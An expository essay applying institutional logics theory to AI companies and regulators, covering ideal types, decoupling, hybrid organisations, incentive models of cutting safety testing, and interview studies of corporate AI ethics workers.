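# How institutional logics shape the norms and practices of AI developers and regulators

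## What institutional logics are and how researchers identify them

An institutional logic is a shared pattern of beliefs, values and practices that defines what is rational and appropriate in a sphere of life, such as the market or the medical profession. The concept comes from sociology and the study of organisations, where scholars use it to explain why people in different positions draw different conclusions from the same facts. Researchers have applied it to publishing houses, hospitals, banks and French restaurants, and more recently to companies that build artificial intelligence.

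A hypothetical case shows how the concept is useful. A company has finished training an AI model and plans to release it in ten days. Staff test whether the model can break into computer networks on its own, and company policy requires extra safeguards if it completes at least 5 of 20 practice intrusions. It completes 3 in the first run. After an engineer gives it better tools, it completes 6, but two of those successes depend on a flaw in the practice network, so nobody can say with confidence whether the policy requires the extra safeguards.

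A safety researcher at the company focuses on the quality of the measurement. The two runs disagree, and a third on a repaired network might settle the matter. The researcher thinks people who understand such tests should judge the result, and that the company should repeat the test and show it to outside specialists, even if that takes three weeks. The product head focuses on the release date. A rival is about to release a comparable model, customers have signed contracts, and the first run, which followed the written protocol, came in under the threshold. The product head thinks the executive who answers for the launch should decide, and that the company should ship on time with the riskiest features switched off. A regulator who learns of the result wants to know whether the company followed the procedure it had filed and whether the law obliges it to report. She thinks the office with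 the legal mandate should decide, and that it should start by requesting the test records in writing, with a deadline and a right of reply.

Each of these people applies a standard of good sense that their colleagues would recognise, and the theory calls that standard a logic. A logic is distinct from the person or department using it. The researcher may own shares in the company, the regulator may hold a doctorate in machine learning, and either can argue from a different logic at another time.

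### Definition and ideal types

The sociologists Robert Alford and Roger Friedland introduced the term "institutional logics" in 1985 to describe the contradictory practices and beliefs of capitalism, state bureaucracy and political democracy (Thornton and Ocasio, *Institutional Logics*, 2008). They developed it in a 1991 essay, which described institutions as patterns of activity that extend beyond any single organisation and combine material practices, through which people make their living, with symbolic systems, through which they make sense of their lives. Each major institution of Western society has a central logic, which guides how people organise activity within it and gives them acceptable reasons for acting and a sense of who they are. People can also build on a logic and use it to their own advantage.

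Later work tends to repeat the definition of institutional logics in Thornton and Ocasio's 1999 study of American college publishers. It describes logics as "the socially constructed, historical patterns of material practices, assumptions, values, beliefs, and rules" through which people sustain themselves, organise time and space, and find meaning in social life. The word "historical" implies that a logic arises at some point and can lose its influence.

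The list of institutions has changed since 1991, when Friedland and Alford named the capitalist market, the bureaucratic state, democracy, the nuclear family and Christianity. Thornton's 2004 book used markets, corporations, professions, states, families and religions. Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury (2012) added community in *Defining the Interinstitutional System*, bringing the current list to seven.

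These seven are ideal types, a tool the theory takes from Max Weber. An ideal type is a deliberately simplified model of how people would act and justify themselves if one logic alone governed them. No real organisation fits one exactly, but researchers compare real organisations against the types. Thornton and Ocasio borrow an example to show why researchers need such a comparison to interpret what actions mean. A woodcutter swinging an axe may be earning a wage, heating a home or enjoying a day off, and an observer who records only the movement cannot tell which.

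Each type has a set of elements, and four of them bear directly on the launch decision. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) explains these four in terms that suit AI companies. Legitimacy concerns the grounds on which an organisation justifies its decisions, and authority concerns who may make binding decisions. Norms define acceptable behaviour. Attention covers the information and risks that people prioritise. The entries below follow Thornton's typology.

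| Element | Profession | Market | Corporation | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Personal expertise | Share price | Market position of the firm | Democratic participation |
| Source of authority | Professional association | Shareholder activism | Top management | Bureaucratic domination (rule by officials) |
| Basis of norms | Membership of the association | Self-interest | Employment in the firm | Citizenship |
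| Basis of attention | Status in the profession | Status in the market | Status in the hierarchy | Status of interest groups |

Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury warn that the cells are illustrations and that their contents will vary with the setting. Some cells don't fit AI companies directly. A privately held developer has no listed share price, and no association licenses AI researchers the way medical boards license doctors. An analyst has to look for equivalents, such as the valuation in a funding round or a researcher's reputation among peers.

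Discussions of AI oversight most often refer to professional, commercial and regulatory logics, which correspond unevenly to the types in the typology. Professional logic corresponds to the profession type, in which expertise, peer judgement and the quality of the work justify a decision. Regulatory logic is the logic of the state applied to oversight, where law, public mandate and due procedure justify a decision. It is narrower than the state type, which also covers matters such as redistribution.

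Commercial logic is shorthand for two types of logic, those of the market and the corporation. Market logic concerns profit and competition, and corporate logic concerns hierarchy and the growth of the firm. In the invented case, the rival's release date is a market consideration, while the product head's power to overrule the researcher comes from the corporate hierarchy. The two logics often support the same decision, but not always. For example, a shareholder who demanded a delay for fear of lawsuits would be using market logic to oppose management.

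The difference between professional and corporate logics also matters for safety researchers employed by companies, because they work under both. Under a professional logic, expertise belongs to the person, and a code of ethics and peer scrutiny keep that person in check. Under a corporate logic, expertise resides in the firm's routines, and managers direct the expert as an employee.

Of the remaining types, community matters most for AI. Its logic rests on membership, shared commitment and reciprocity, as in open-source software. Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury (2015) point out in *The Institutional Logics Perspective* that the theory does not specify in advance how many logics will influence a given setting or which will dominate. Researchers have to determine this case by case.

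### Logics, incentives, norms, practices and routines

An incentive is a reward or penalty attached to an action, such as a bonus that the product head gets for shipping. A sceptic might think incentives are enough to explain the product head's behaviour. Institutional theorists accept that people pursue money, power and status, but they add that the prevailing logic shapes what people regard as a gain and which ways of pursuing it they consider acceptable.

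The best evidence for this in the early literature comes from college publishing between 1958 and 1990. The industry moved from an editorial logic, which treated publishing as a profession built on relations between authors and editors, to a market logic, which treated it as a business like any other. Thornton and Ocasio report that competition for resources was greater in the editorial period but affected companies' decisions more in the market period. If incentives alone drove conduct, competition should have had more effect in the editorial period, when it was stronger. The statistical models control for factors such as firm size, firm age and economic conditions. But they use historical periods to represent the two logics, so other changes between the periods could account for part of the result.

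Incentives can depend on a logic. Thornton and Ocasio cite Zajac and Westphal's study of how the American stock market responded when companies bought back their own shares. Investors reacted unfavourably until the 1980s, when the view of managers as agents of the shareholders took hold. After that they reacted favourably.

A norm is narrower than a logic. "Do not release a model before the test results are in" is a norm. The logic around it includes the assumptions that make the rule seem sensible, who is entitled to enforce it, and the excuses colleagues will accept for breaking it. Thornton and Ocasio draw on March and Olsen's distinction between a logic of consequences, in which people ask what they stand to gain, and a logic of appropriateness, in which they ask what someone in their position ought to do. A logic can contain dominant and subsidiary norms that conflict, so people follow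 any one of them only with some probability. Scholars still disagree about how norms and logics are related. Modell (2026), in *Institutional Logics Versus Norm Circles*, compares the logics approach with one that starts from the groups who uphold a particular norm, and asks whether the two approaches compete or complement each other.

Practices are the visible part of a logic. *Dynamics of Organizational Practices and Identities* (2012), another chapter by Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury, uses carpentry to distinguish a practice from an activity. Pounding a nail is an activity with little meaning in itself, while professional carpentry is a practice because it gives order and meaning to many such acts. Similarly, in an AI company, typing a hostile prompt is an activity, and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find faults before release, is a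 practice. A routine is the fixed sequence in which an organisation carries out a practice. For example, a red team might always start six weeks before launch, file its report on a standard form and obtain two signatures. A company can keep this routine while the logic behind it changes, for instance if it once used the reports to decide whether to launch but now uses them as material for press releases. The chapter treats logics and practices as loosely coupled, and leaves it to empirical research to establish how far a change in one changes the other.

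### Fields, hybrids and decoupling

An organisational field is the set of organisations that deal with and watch one another. In AI it includes the companies that train models, outside evaluators, standards bodies, regulators and investors. Thornton and Ocasio insist that logics operate within a field but do not originate there. On this view, an AI evaluator's idea of good evidence comes largely from science as a profession, although the field may reshape it.

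Organisations in a field depend on legitimacy, the general acceptance that their conduct is proper. Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures to meet outside expectations, whether or not the structures help with the work. In 1983, DiMaggio and Powell built on this argument to identify three sources of isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in one field to grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from law and from powerful bodies on which an organisation depends. Normative pressure comes from professions, through shared training and networks. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy one another, typically when they are unsure what to do. If several AI companies publish almost identical safety policies, a statute may have required them, staff who trained together may have written them, or the other companies may have copied the first. Similar documents are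 therefore weak evidence about the logic behind them. The logics approach arose partly in reaction to research that tracked the spread of such similarities but not their meaning to the people involved.

Institutional complexity arises when an organisation faces incompatible demands from several logics. The company in the invented case faces them for ten days, while a hospital does so permanently. Thornton and Ocasio discuss a study by Scott and colleagues of health care in the San Francisco Bay Area, a field that professional logic had once dominated. Professional, state and managerial-market logics came to exist there side by side, with none in control.

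A hybrid organisation has more than one logic at its core, like a company controlled by a nonprofit, so the conflict between logics is built into its structure. Raynard (2016), in *Deconstructing Complexity*, notes that scholars have studied hybrids in social enterprise, microfinance, health care and academic science, and have found them hard to sustain because combining several logics creates problems both inside the organisation and in its dealings with outsiders. A company can also use the language of a logic that doesn't affect its decisions, and researchers need a separate test to distinguish this from a true hybrid.

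Decoupling is a common response to such pressures, and it takes two forms. In the first, daily practice diverges from formal policy. For example, the company's rules require a test before every release, but managers set the release date first and read the results afterwards. Meyer and Rowan saw this as a defence that lets an organisation satisfy outsiders while protecting its core work. Later authors added that managers may decouple knowingly to make a good impression. In the second form, staff follow the policy but it doesn't achieve the intended result. The company runs all 20 practice intrusions exactly according to the protocol, but the exercises provide little evidence of what the model could do to a real network. An inspector who checks compliance will miss this second problem, though they can catch the first.

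### Three ways of finding a logic in data

Researchers cannot observe an institutional logic directly, so they infer it from what people do, write and say. Sarkar and Faik, following a scheme by Reay and Jones, describe three ways of doing this.

In pattern matching, the analyst first picks the ideal types likely to matter, then works out what each would look like in the setting and compares the evidence with it element by element. For the invented launch, the analyst would ask who signed the release, what reasons the signatory gave and which risks reached the agenda. Sarkar and Faik suggest similar questions about how a company collects the human judgements that it uses to train a model. The pattern fits community logic if the company treats a community's views as legitimate input in their own right, and market logic if it buys judgements from a contractor.

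The main weakness of matching is that analysts tend to find the types they started with. Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury reply that all inquiry starts from categories and that stating them openly guards against hidden bias. Even then, analysts can overlook a logic that is missing from their list or mistake it for the closest type on it. In *History, Society, and Institutions*, Ocasio, Mauskapf and Steele (2016) argue that societal logics are products of history and collective memory, not types that hold for all periods. If they are right, types that scholars developed by studying twentieth-century publishing and accounting may fit an AI company poorly. Matching is also the method most open to the objection that the theory is circular.

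Word counting, which Sarkar and Faik call pattern deduction, starts with a list of terms for each logic and measures how often they occur in documents. It can cover long periods and many organisations. Dunn and Jones tracked the language of science and of care in American medical education over 95 years, and related the rise of care to the growth of public health schools and to disputes among physicians. Researchers studying AI companies would count terms in policies, press releases and executives' speeches.

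The words people use show how they present a decision, which may differ from how they reached it. Thornton and colleagues summarise a study by Jones and Livne-Tarandach, which found that architects combined the vocabularies of business, profession and state to appeal to different clients. Word counts from such texts would reflect salesmanship as well as conviction. Researchers can also disagree about which words signal which logic. Sarkar and Faik offer "return on investment" as a sign of corporate logic and "value for money" as a sign of market logic, but another analyst could reasonably swap them. Meanings also change over time. Ruef found that as the market logic spread through American health care, the meaning of categories such as "hospital" shifted towards finance.

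In pattern induction, the researcher interviews people, sits in on meetings and derives categories from what they say and do. This can reveal a logic that is missing from existing lists. Robert Jackall, who studied managers in American corporations in the 1980s, found that careers depended on loyalty to a patron as much as on formal rank, a mix he called "patrimonial bureaucracy". A researcher who started with the corporate ideal type might have recorded only the formal hierarchy.

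Induction helps researchers discover logics but makes their findings harder to compare, because categories that grow out of one company may not transfer to the next, and two researchers may name the same thing differently. Thornton and Ocasio also describe a bias in which a researcher close to the action is more likely to see a power struggle where wider institutional forces are also at work. At the invented company, for example, an interviewer might come away with a story about two managers who dislike each other.

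Thornton and Ocasio recommend combining methods, as they did in their research on publishing. They drew the editorial and market types from interviews and archives, used the types to derive hypotheses, and tested these on records of executive succession across the industry. They also checked the types against the experience of publishers, one of whom, a former head of Jossey-Bass, went on to use them in a leadership course. Such recognition is good evidence that the types make sense to practitioners, though people may recognise a description of their industry without having acted on the logic it describes.

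## Theory: how competing logics become rules and routines

A theory of institutional logics has to explain how shared ideas about what is sensible become specific rules, such as a requirement that a form have two signatures. The explanation starts with attention. Managers receive more information than they can deal with, so what an organisation does depends on what its decision-makers notice. Ocasio set out this view of firms in 1997, and he and Thornton then combined it with institutional logics. People who work under a given logic see some issues as urgent and some answers as sensible, while other issues never reach the agenda.

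Once managers recognise a problem, they choose a measure to track it, make someone responsible for improving that measure, and write down a procedure so that the work continues when staff change. Suppose executives at an AI company see rivals' release dates as their main problem. They start counting the days between the end of training and the launch, and make a launch manager responsible for reducing that number. The manager writes a checklist that gives safety testing ten days. A tester who needs three weeks must now ask the launch manager for an exception, even though nobody decided that testing was unimportant. If the executives had worried about false test results instead, the same steps might have produced a measure of how often repeated tests agree, a head of evaluation, and a rule against launching on the basis of a single test run.

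Thornton and Ocasio (1999), in *Institutional Logics and the Historical Contingency of Power in Organizations*, tested part of this chain on the college publishers that had moved from an editorial to a market logic. They studied executive succession, the replacement of a publisher's chief. After dating the shift, they used event history models to estimate how a publisher's characteristics raised or lowered the rate of succession, and compared the two periods. In the editorial period, executives attended to relations between authors and editors and to internal growth, and succession depended on the organisation's size and structure. In the market period, they attended to competition for resources and growth by acquisition, and succession depended on the product market and on the buying and selling of companies.

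These results support a link between the prevailing logic and the grounds on which companies replace their leaders. The models don't include data on what executives discussed, so the evidence for the middle step, attention, comes from the interviews. In *Dynamics of Organizational Practices and Identities*, Thornton and colleagues argue that influence can also run from practices to logics, so a logic may change when people alter a practice or establish a new one. For example, if a company adopts a ten-day testing window in response to one rival, new staff could come to believe that responsible testing takes ten days.

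### How much conflict to expect

The publishers largely exchanged one logic for another, but many organisations have several at once. Scholars disagree about the consequences. Some report destructive conflict, while others report coexistence or useful blending. Besharov and Smith (2014), in *Multiple Institutional Logics in Organizations*, argue that the consequences depend on the logics' compatibility and centrality. Compatibility is the extent to which the logics imply consistent and mutually reinforcing actions. Disagreement over goals lowers it more than disagreement over means. Centrality is the extent to which members treat more than one logic as equally valid and relevant to the organisation's core work. It is low when one logic governs that work and the others are peripheral.

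| | High compatibility | Low compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| **High centrality** | Aligned: minimal conflict | Contested: extensive conflict |
| **Low centrality** | Dominant: no conflict | Estranged: moderate conflict |

An AI company would be aligned if its customers paid for the same thorough testing that its researchers wanted to do. It would be contested if testing regularly delayed profitable launches and both the researchers and the heads of product could block a decision. It would be estranged if the researchers still objected to the launches but had no say over them.

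A company can therefore reduce conflict without reconciling its competing logics, by moving safety staff away from launch decisions. A company with little conflict may have settled its disagreements, or it may have excluded one side from decisions. Besharov and Smith's framework is conceptual. Researchers who test it need to measure compatibility separately from conflict, because if they infer incompatibility from the number of quarrels, they will find the predicted relationship whatever the facts are.

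### Responses to outside pressure

In 1991, the management scholar Christine Oliver listed five responses to institutional pressure, from passive to active: acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation. Suppose a regulator asks the invented company for its test records. The company acquiesces if it hands them over and compromises if it bargains for a shorter summary. It avoids the demand if it moves the testing to a contractor outside the regulator's reach, or produces paperwork that hides the gaps. It defies the regulator if it openly refuses or sues. It engages in manipulation if it tries to change the demand itself, for instance by lobbying for a narrower legal definition of a test record.

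Oliver expected more resistance where compliance brings little legitimacy or profit, where several outside groups make conflicting demands, and where legal enforcement is weak. Amy Winecoff and Elizabeth Watkins later used Oliver's five responses to interpret interviews at AI start-ups.

A company that faces two logics can also adopt whole practices from each and keep them intact, which Pache and Santos (2013) call selective coupling. *Inside the Hybrid Organization* found this in four social enterprises that helped people into work while selling goods or services, and so answered to both a social welfare logic and a commercial one. Earlier literature had led the researchers to expect either decoupling or compromises that partly satisfied each side. Selective coupling let the enterprises show outsiders on both sides practices they recognised, without having to fake compliance.

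The mixture depended on an organisation's origins. In an earlier working paper, Pache and Santos (2011) report that enterprises with roots in the social sector already had legitimacy and borrowed freely from both logics. Those with commercial roots lacked it and adopted mostly social practices to gain acceptance. Judging social commitment by visible practices would therefore have overrated the commercial entrants. Similarly, a commercial AI company with conspicuous safety practices may be responding to suspicion, although the practices can still be real.

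Four cases can show that a strategy exists but not how common it is. In *Navigating Institutional Plurality*, Mair, Mayer and Lutz (2015) surveyed 70 social enterprises about their governance and found two groups. One gave priority to a single logic, and the other combined selective coupling with defiance and innovation. Selective coupling is one pattern among several even in the sector where researchers first described it.

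Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, questioned an assumption that all of these accounts share, that the outside demand exists before the organisation responds. Her *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 American organisations to study responses to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination but left open what an employer had to do to comply. Employers created visible signs of compliance, such as anti-discrimination offices and grievance procedures, and personnel specialists and lawyers spread them between organisations. Edelman and colleagues later studied federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked, which meant that the regulated firms had helped to decide what the law required of them.

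Edelman's account has better empirical support than most theory in this area, though the evidence comes from employment law. It should apply to AI where a statute uses broad terms such as "reasonable" or "appropriate", enforcement is limited, and companies write the first detailed procedures. A regulator that sets a numerical threshold and runs its own tests leaves companies less room to define compliance themselves.

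### Theories written for AI

Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2023) argue that AI governance practices and institutional logics shape each other, whereas most early writing on AI ethics assumed that organisations translate principles such as fairness into practice. They discuss four logics: AI ethics principlism, managerial rationalism, IT professionalism and regulatory oversight. People cite a logic to justify a practice, and they sustain the logic by carrying out the practice. For example, a company might cite ethical principles to justify an impact assessment, then run it as a management exercise with deadlines and a budget. The paper is conceptual and illustrates the argument with an analysis of ChatGPT.

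It is doubtful that all four are logics in the strict sense. *Towards a flatter ontology of institutional logics*, a review of 95 empirical studies of health care and higher education, found that what scholars present as a new logic in a field is often an ideology. The review defines an ideology as a fairly rigid doctrine that individuals hold and press on their organisations, whereas a logic reaches individuals from the wider society. AI ethics principlism could be either, and so could the "safety logic" that Sarkar and Faik mention, which isn't among the seven institutional orders they start from. If safety is an ideology held by committed employees, a company may lose it when they leave.

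Sarkar and Faik's framework covers the decisions organisations make when aligning generative AI, such as whose judgements they use as training data and which principles they write down. It has five components. The analyst first identifies the logics behind these decisions, and second, works out how they relate to one another. Third, to assess effects on other fields, the analyst looks for a logic that the developer and the receiving field share, and asks whether anything in that field limits it, as faculty control of the curriculum limits the market logic in universities. Fourth, the analyst examines whether the organisation absorbs outside pressures, and fifth, links each logic to characteristic risks and harms. Professional logic brings a risk of gatekeeping by experts, and market logic brings a risk that others bear the burdens.

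The second component includes a test for telling a true hybrid from a hijacked logic, which supplies persuasive language while another logic decides. Sarkar and Faik build here on a study by McPherson and Sauder, and begin by excluding decisions in which the secondary logic could not have applied. Secrecy rules may prevent a company from consulting the public about a security flaw, and public consultation makes no sense for setting a numerical training parameter, so its absence in either case is uninformative. For the remaining decisions they propose three indicators:

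- **Durability:** whether the secondary logic persists over a long period or appears only on particular occasions.
- **Integration:** whether it shapes core practices such as evaluation and accountability, or only a few isolated decisions.
- **Conflict resolution:** whether the organisation has a lasting way to handle clashes between the logics, such as separate roles with defined responsibilities.

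Sarkar and Faik apply the framework only to an invented case, a university that buys an AI tutoring system, and leave real cases to future work. Even this case shows how much depends on the analyst's judgement. They classify the relation between professional and market logics as a hybrid, partly because the university has signed a long contract. The contract shows that the purchase will last, but it is little evidence of whether teaching standards will keep influencing it. They also cite the market-driven reasons for buying the system as evidence of integration, but these show the strength of the market logic, and the doubt is about the professional one. The most convincing of their three grounds is the committee's final say over deployment, because it gives teaching staff a place to object. A stricter analyst could classify the same case as hijacked. The indicators need agreed thresholds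 before anyone applies them to the records of real AI companies.

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, makes the more pessimistic prediction that growing regulatory pressure may expand the visible governance of AI while weakening an organisation's actual control over it, meaning the ability to decide how a system behaves, to change it and to stop it. Frimpong describes four mechanisms. Authority fragments, as when a bank divides an automated lending system among its technology, compliance, legal, data and operations teams. Organisations add symbolic bodies, such as advisory committees without a veto. Control moves to outside vendors while the organisation stays accountable for the results. People who have overlapping duties and fear liability hesitate to intervene, which Frimpong calls authority paralysis.

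A decoupled ethics committee has no effect on the work, whereas under the inversion hypothesis the committee makes control worse, because an engineer needs one more party's agreement before shutting down a faulty system. The first four of Frimpong's six propositions correspond to the mechanisms. The fifth is that inversion occurs where formal governance grows without a matching concentration of authority, and the sixth is that the effect is stronger where AI systems are complex, vendors supply them and internal authority is weak.

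Frimpong presents the propositions as exploratory and calls for systematic tests. The fifth needs reformulating first, because the signs Frimpong lists for inversion, extensive formal governance combined with weak authority, are also its supposed causes. Causation could also run the other way, if organisations with poor control attract more rules. A fair test would measure how long organisations take to suspend a faulty system before and after a new rule, and compare the change with that in similar organisations the rule does not cover. The vendor mechanism applies mainly to banks, hospitals and other buyers of AI. Frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models, control their own systems and would be more exposed to fragmentation and paralysis.

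### Incentives as a rival explanation

A simpler theory also predicts that competition weakens safety work. Suppose a company cares only about its own profit. It will test for one more week if

Δp × L > r

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of a serious failure that the week brings, L is what such a failure would cost the company, and r is the profit it loses by waiting. If a week of testing lowers the probability by half a percentage point and a failure would cost $2 billion, the week is worth $10 million. The company tests when waiting costs $6 million and ships when a rival's approaching launch pushes that cost to $15 million. Harm to outsiders enters the calculation only if the company has to pay for it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman developed a more elaborate version in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams race to build advanced AI and can gain speed by skimping on precautions.

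If safety testing shrank as competition grew, either this model or a shift towards market logic could explain it. The sociologists Schneiberg and Clemens warn that the two kinds of explanation can be impossible to tell apart empirically, particularly if culture itself produces the habit of maximising utility. They add that institutional researchers have worked harder to show associations than to distinguish between mechanisms.

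Some observations would still help to distinguish the incentive model from the logics approach. If two companies with similar finances and legal exposure face the same rival launch, the incentive model predicts similar cuts to testing. A large difference that depended on who had authority over the launch, or on what staff had learned to regard as adequate evidence, would favour the logics approach. When a rival drops out, r falls, and a company that responds only to incentives should soon lengthen its tests again, although the cost of reorganising could delay the change. A company that has come to regard ten days as normal should keep to ten days. The two explanations also differ on which tests are cut. A company responding only to incentives would drop the tests that take longest for the least reduction in risk, whereas managers under a strong market logic might drop a quick and useful test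 because no customer asks about it.

Evidence of this kind exists for older industries. Friedland and Arjaliès (2024), in *Speaking for Human Being*, cite two studies in which companies departed from what profit maximisation would predict. Lee and Lounsbury found that American petroleum and petrochemical companies handled benzene waste and reacted to changes in the cost of emissions differently depending on how environmentalist or conservative the surrounding community was. Controlling for firm performance, Greenwood and colleagues found that Spanish firms in the 1990s cut fewer jobs in some regions and where families owned more of the firm. They attributed this to regionalist politics and to family values rooted in the Catholic Church.

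Incentives could also explain some of these findings, since a hostile community imposes costs through protests and lawsuits, and a regional government may reward firms that keep their staff. The unequal reactions to emission costs are harder to explain this way, because they suggest that companies gave the same kind of price signal different weight. Similarly, the publishing study found that competition had more effect under the market logic. Neither result rules out incentives, and a realistic account of an AI company will probably need r and L to describe the pressure it faces, and the prevailing logic to explain which costs its managers count.

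### Circularity, power and norm circles

A different objection is that the theory explains nothing because it assumes its conclusion. Alvesson, Hallett and Spicer (2019), in *Uninhibited Institutionalisms*, complain that scholars use "institution" for quite different phenomena. They also argue that the definition of a logic is so broad, including even practices, that it leaves little for the logic to explain. For example, an analyst's reasoning is circular if they infer a market logic from a company's short testing window and then use that logic to explain the short window.

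Friedland and Arjaliès accept that a logic can't explain what it already is, so they say researchers must first establish whether coherent sets of practices exist independently of the people who carry them out. Their example is a study of intimacy among university students, which used a statistical technique that maps which practices and people go together. The words, feelings and gestures of love formed a pattern that depended little on a student's class, gender or attractiveness. Friedland and Arjaliès describe institutional logics as, for now, "more an approach, less a theory". They add that most regularities in social life do not depend on an institutional logic, and that scarcity or hunger can explain a good deal.

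This defends the concept as a way to describe organisations but largely gives up on using it to explain them. To explain conduct by a logic, researchers have to establish the logic from one body of evidence and the conduct from another. For example, they could identify a lab's logic from its hiring criteria and training materials in one year and use it to predict release decisions in the next. The publishing study came close, since it tested its two types on separate records.

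Critics such as Hugh Willmott and Kamal Munir object that institutional theorists describe shared meanings and overlook domination. Friedland and Arjaliès reply that Friedland and Alford devised the approach to study systemic power, which lies in arrangements such as private property rather than in any one group's decisions. They admit that this concern later faded, partly because scholars who took up the approach wanted to make capitalism more efficient and humane. They also acknowledge that if logics determine what counts as a source of power, it is hard to use power to explain why one logic displaces another. Overlooking power could be a serious omission in studies of AI companies. An account that attributes a safety team's defeat to commercial logic is incomplete if it leaves out who could dismiss the board or withdraw the computing budget.

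Modell also discusses the criticisms that researchers treat their ideal types as real things and fit observations to them afterwards, and that the search for general patterns strips away local context. He examines an alternative that starts from norm circles, groups of people committed to endorsing and enforcing a particular norm. Most people belong to several circles, which can reinforce or counteract one another. Baker and Modell used this idea to study social responsibility at a manufacturing company. Two circles, one around management knowledge and one around customer demands, together supported a narrow view of responsibility as a route to financial gain. A circle concerned with labour rights had less influence because it overlapped with the others only temporarily.

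Modell concludes that the two approaches are mostly distinct alternatives, though researchers can combine them if they treat logics as durable features of society and use norm circles to show how particular groups turn those logics into enforceable norms. Norm-circle researchers have rarely studied when overlapping circles lead people to break a norm. The advantage of the norm-circle approach for studying AI companies is that it directs researchers to people they can identify. Someone studying the norm against releasing a model before the test results arrive would ask who objects when a manager breaks it, and whether those people also belong to the group that sets the launch date.

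## Interviews with people responsible for ethics in technology companies

In the late 2010s, large technology companies began to hire people to ask whether their products might harm someone. Much of the hiring was prompted by public scandals, such as the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 American presidential election and the discovery of racial bias in facial recognition. Researchers then interviewed these employees about their work and who listened to them. The main studies appeared between 2019 and 2024 and deal mostly with fairness, privacy and discrimination. They describe an earlier period and bear only indirectly on the staff who test today's models for dangerous capabilities, but they show in detail what happens to a professional concern inside a commercial organisation.

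### Ethics owners

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, call these employees "ethics owners", because in corporate usage the owner of a project answers for it across several departments. They interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California, and drew on their own fieldwork and on texts. Fifteen of the 17 were team leaders or held senior posts that included some responsibility for ethics. The other two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody.

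Nearly all the interviewees cited outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. They had to turn public criticism into practices their employers could use, while working under the same assumptions the critics were attacking. One had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for screening out problematic business customers.

Metcalf and colleagues group those assumptions into three logics. Meritocracy is the belief that the most able people should solve a problem. Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical solutions, and market fundamentalism is the belief that an unrestricted market will reward the best solutions. Market fundamentalism is close to the market type in Thornton's typology. Meritocracy resembles professional logic because it ties authority to personal ability. The interviews suggest that such a logic can work against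 caution, because companies sometimes treated engineers as the best judges of whether a possible harm was realistic, which left the engineers free to dismiss it. Solutionism matches none of the seven types and may be closer to an ideology. Metcalf and colleagues say that the three logics are hard to separate, so their interviews cannot establish which one lay behind a particular decision.

The market limited what ethics owners asked for. A senior research leader said staff would ignore any review they saw as a useless roadblock, because nothing obliged them to take part. An executive worried that a company following rules its rivals ignored would be at a disadvantage. Another interviewee said ethics never earns a company money but can save it a lot. As companies matured, responsibility tended to move from engineering managers to boards and general counsels, who treated ethics as one more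 legal or reputational risk.

Metcalf and colleagues warn that routine procedures for accepting risk may gradually make ethical failures seem normal. They also warn of "blinkered isomorphism", their term for companies copying one another's blind spots. Firms study public scandals and publicise their own responses, yet rarely discuss products they decided not to launch, so competitors learn which scandals to avoid but little about decisions that worked. The explanation is plausible, though testing it would require records of cancelled products, which companies seldom release.

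### Responsibility without authority

Many people who did this work had no official mandate for it. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people, 21 of them based in the United States, at 19 organisations in late 2019. They found interviewees through contacts and referrals, and left out people who only did research. Eleven of the 26 volunteered to do this work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone.

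Most interviewees described employers that acted only when the press or a regulator pushed them. Some made use of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already being prepared for release.

Accountability was also unclear. One interviewee said that raising a new issue prompted the question "Whose job is this?", and several said that managers listened to them because they were senior. Performance reviews often left out ethics work, while product teams counted clicks, new users and revenue. A few employers had introduced review processes and measures of their own, but rigid incentives could still discourage staff from dealing with the problems they found. In Besharov and Smith's terms, these organisations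 were closer to estranged than contested, because people with ethical objections rarely had a say over the core work. When Rakova and colleagues presented early findings at a workshop, several of the 13 discussion groups asked for the power to veto AI systems regardless of other considerations.

Later interviews covered people with more formal roles. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting companies with at least about 6,000 employees. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars, which show how the field presents itself in public. The evidence about daily work comes from the interviews.

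Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly and willing to help in principle, but launch dates got in the way. Executives set the dates with investors' expectations in mind, and product managers controlled the time and money needed for fairness tests. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were expensive.

Metrics were another obstacle. Companies judged their teams by a few figures, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics workers struggled to express their results in that form. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that it would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by restricting it, but he never saw strong enough evidence. In terms of the earlier incentive model, the company's existing metrics automatically recorded the cost of restraint, r, while someone had to prove the expected harm,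 Δp × L, from data the company collected poorly. A company that cared only about profit would want good estimates of both. The imbalance therefore looks more like a result of what managers had learned to notice than of the pursuit of profit, although the cost of measuring rare harms could explain part of it.

Frequent reorganisations made matters worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics workers depended on personal relationships because they had no formal authority, and a reorganisation could remove the one manager who supported them.

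Raising a concern was a personal risk. One interviewee, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected that he would have to blow the whistle if something went wrong near a launch, and he had no protection. Colleagues' promotions depended on meeting deadlines, so anyone who asked for a delay threatened other people's careers as well as their own. Interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups bore more of this risk, because they felt more obliged to speak and met more hostility when they did. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

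Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that some ethics teams were too isolated to create much conflict.

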